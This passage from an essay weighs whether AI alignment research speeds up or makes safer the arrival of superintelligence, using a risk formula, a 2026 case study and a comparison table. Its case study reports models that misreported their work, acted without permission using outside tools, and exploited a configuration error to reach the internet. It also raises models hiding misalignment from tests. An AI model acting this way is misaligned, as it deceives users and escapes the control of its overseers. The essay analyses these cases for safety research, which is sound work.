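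A critic in the discussion that followed thought the speedup was far larger. He guessed that ChatGPT sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities would have, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano answered that the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that some product would soon have made this clear. He thought that if people credited every event in AI with an effect this large, the total would be many times the actual investment.

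It matters a great deal whether RLHF shortened the time for preparation by a few days or a year. Suppose each year of preparation lowers the transition risk by one percentage point. Losing three days then adds less than 0.01 points of risk, so RLHF needed to improve the chance of alignment only very slightly to be worthwhile. Losing a year adds a whole point, which is much harder to offset. Neither man could measure the effect, but it seems unlikely that one training method brought superintelligence forward by as much as a year when close substitutes existed.

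Christiano's point about substitutes applies to the benefits of RLHF as well as the harms. If somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, they would also have supplied most of its safety benefits. Replaceability shrinks both the benefits and the harms, but the formula depends on the ratio between them, so he needs a separate reason to think that the ratio was favourable.

He argues that researchers who hope to align systems too capable for people to check have to learn how to train systems that people can check. Several of their ideas, such as having two AIs debate while a person judges, use the same techniques as RLHF. Until somebody has built the simple version, critics can only speculate about how it will fail. Dai anticipates this argument and accepts that work on a legible problem may be a step towards solving a less legible one. But he asks whether researchers could work on still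 more obscure problems, where progress wouldn't hasten deployment.

Christiano also thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by leaving it hard to use. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that miserable taxpayers will turn against new taxes. Companies would underestimate their models for a few more years and then catch up suddenly, as they might after a pause. He expects most useful safety research to happen when people can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

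The two sides differ less in practice than this suggests. In the same discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, one reader pointed to a 2023 talk by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris imagines a company that is about to build transformative AI and is handling alignment as sensibly as it can, and asks what he could add to its plans. As the reader interprets him, he looks for problems that companies don't see yet but will recognise before they launch. Nielsen and Dai both want researchers to avoid work that companies will pay for anyway, and this rule would steer them away from it. But the reader also worries that by preparing for the kind of AI that companies now build, researchers may strengthen the belief that nobody will build any other kind.

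### What developers did in 2026

Several decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic give some evidence of how alignment affects what companies build.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help but did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily.

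This supports the halt assumption. A company gave up a product just before its annual conference because researchers had found the model misaligned. If the model had passed its tests, customers would probably have been using it in October, so better alignment would have brought the release forward, as Dai fears.

But we can infer little from the decision about whether OpenAI will eventually build a superintelligence. The company said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't remove every danger. Mint notes that many of the known incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems involved models that OpenAI never intended to release.

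The episode also shows the value of testing, which the formula above leaves out by using the same b for aligned and misaligned systems, as if developers couldn't tell them apart. If tests halved the chance that anyone launches a misaligned superintelligence, from 90% to 45%, and left the chance for an aligned one at 90%, the expected value of the future in the main example would rise from 0.46 to about 0.69. This gain comes entirely from stopping bad launches, with no change in q. Most realistic research programmes would gain less by raising q, at 0.36 points of value per half-point. The tests help only if they can catch the misalignment, and a superintelligence might be much better at hiding it than GPT-6.1 Astra was.

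OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October after tightening its security and fixing flaws that its own AI agents had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Safety work allowed development to resume, but it brought training forward only by days, and OpenAI would hardly have abandoned its main business if the repairs had taken longer.

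Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 suggests the opposite. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but the company dropped that commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

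A company that will continue whether or not its safety measures are ready has a high b and a low c. Alignment researchers can't be blamed for its decision to continue, and they can still make the result safer. The news therefore strengthened the case for alignment research, though it was bad for anyone who hoped to prevent superintelligence.

It may also have made b harder to reduce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He credits the old policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, an idea later incorporated into state laws. So one company's example can spread, though in this case the practice of writing a safety policy spread more reliably than the willingness to stop.

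Anthropic did slow down in November, without renewing the pledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security, and may extend the delay in January. It is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The rise could have many causes, but investors evidently didn't think that six weeks spent on alignment would ruin the company. This fits Nielsen's view that the market pays for this kind of safety.

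In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can change the odds that AI goes well, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to. In the terms used here, he thinks careful companies can raise q a great deal. He also tries to raise it at other companies, for instance by telling new recruits to let the firms they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. But he admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads the field, and that leading speeds the field up. He therefore acknowledges that his strategy raises c above zero, though he has strong reason to play this down.

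He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He would like the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The company wants a longer wait for everyone than it will adopt alone, which suggests that competition limits its caution more than any unsolved alignment problem does.

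These decisions suggest that alignment changes when companies release particular models, by days or months, but has little effect on whether they keep developing AI. If so, c is well below 1.2, and alignment research is worthwhile even for someone who would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence. However, the evidence comes from two companies in a single year, and both were explaining their own conduct. There were also no strong laws on superintelligence, so the companies decided for themselves when a system was safe enough.

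### Misuse, governance and biodefence

The same calculation can compare alignment research with other ways to reduce the risk. Work against misuse, such as auditing systems for secret loyalties, raises A because it makes a future with an aligned superintelligence less likely to end in a coup or a war. Biodefence, such as better masks and spare vaccine factories, raises both A and N because it protects people whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Governance here means laws and treaties that lower b, though governance can also raise A.

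The table shows how much each improvement adds to the expected value of the future, in hundredths, when A is 0.8, N is 1 and M is 0.

| Improvement | b = 90%, q = 50% | b = 30%, q = 50% | b = 90%, q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: q rises by one point | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Misuse: A rises by 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Biodefence: A and N both rise by 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Governance: b falls by one point | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

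Alignment research is the top priority when superintelligence is likely and may well be misaligned. Work against misuse helps only if alignment succeeds, since a misaligned superintelligence would not follow its owner's orders. That work therefore becomes more valuable as alignment improves, and by the time q reaches 90% it is worth more than alignment research. A world close to solving alignment should be moving people from alignment research to work against misuse.

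Biodefence does well in every column because it doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. But the table compares equal improvements, and some may be harder to achieve than others. Perfect protection would raise N by about 0.03 on Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, but by only 0.0001 on the median superforecaster's figure for extinction. Dai also thinks attack will probably turn out to be easier than defence, which would reduce what defensive technology can achieve. Someone who accepts the low estimates should treat biodefence mainly as a way to save lives in ordinary pandemics.

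The cost of each improvement matters as well. Companies already fund the kinds of alignment that help sell their products, so a donor who funds more of that work may add very little. Nobody sells protection against coups, and governments have been cutting their spending on pandemic vaccines. Nielsen warns that people who choose such work will often earn less and have less prestige than they would at an AI company. That is a drawback for them, but it also suggests that the easiest improvements in these areas have yet to be made.

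Governance can also change the value of alignment research. Suppose a treaty forbids launching a superintelligence before 2040, and countries obey it. Until then, researchers can work on alignment without bringing the launch forward, so c is zero and Dai's objection no longer applies. A compulsory waiting period between models would have a similar but smaller effect.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Such a ban would have the opposite effect. If it worked perfectly, nobody would build a misaligned superintelligence, so alignment research could not prevent one. The research could instead lift the ban, replacing a future worth N with one worth A. Alignment work would then be worth doing only if an aligned superintelligence is better than none.
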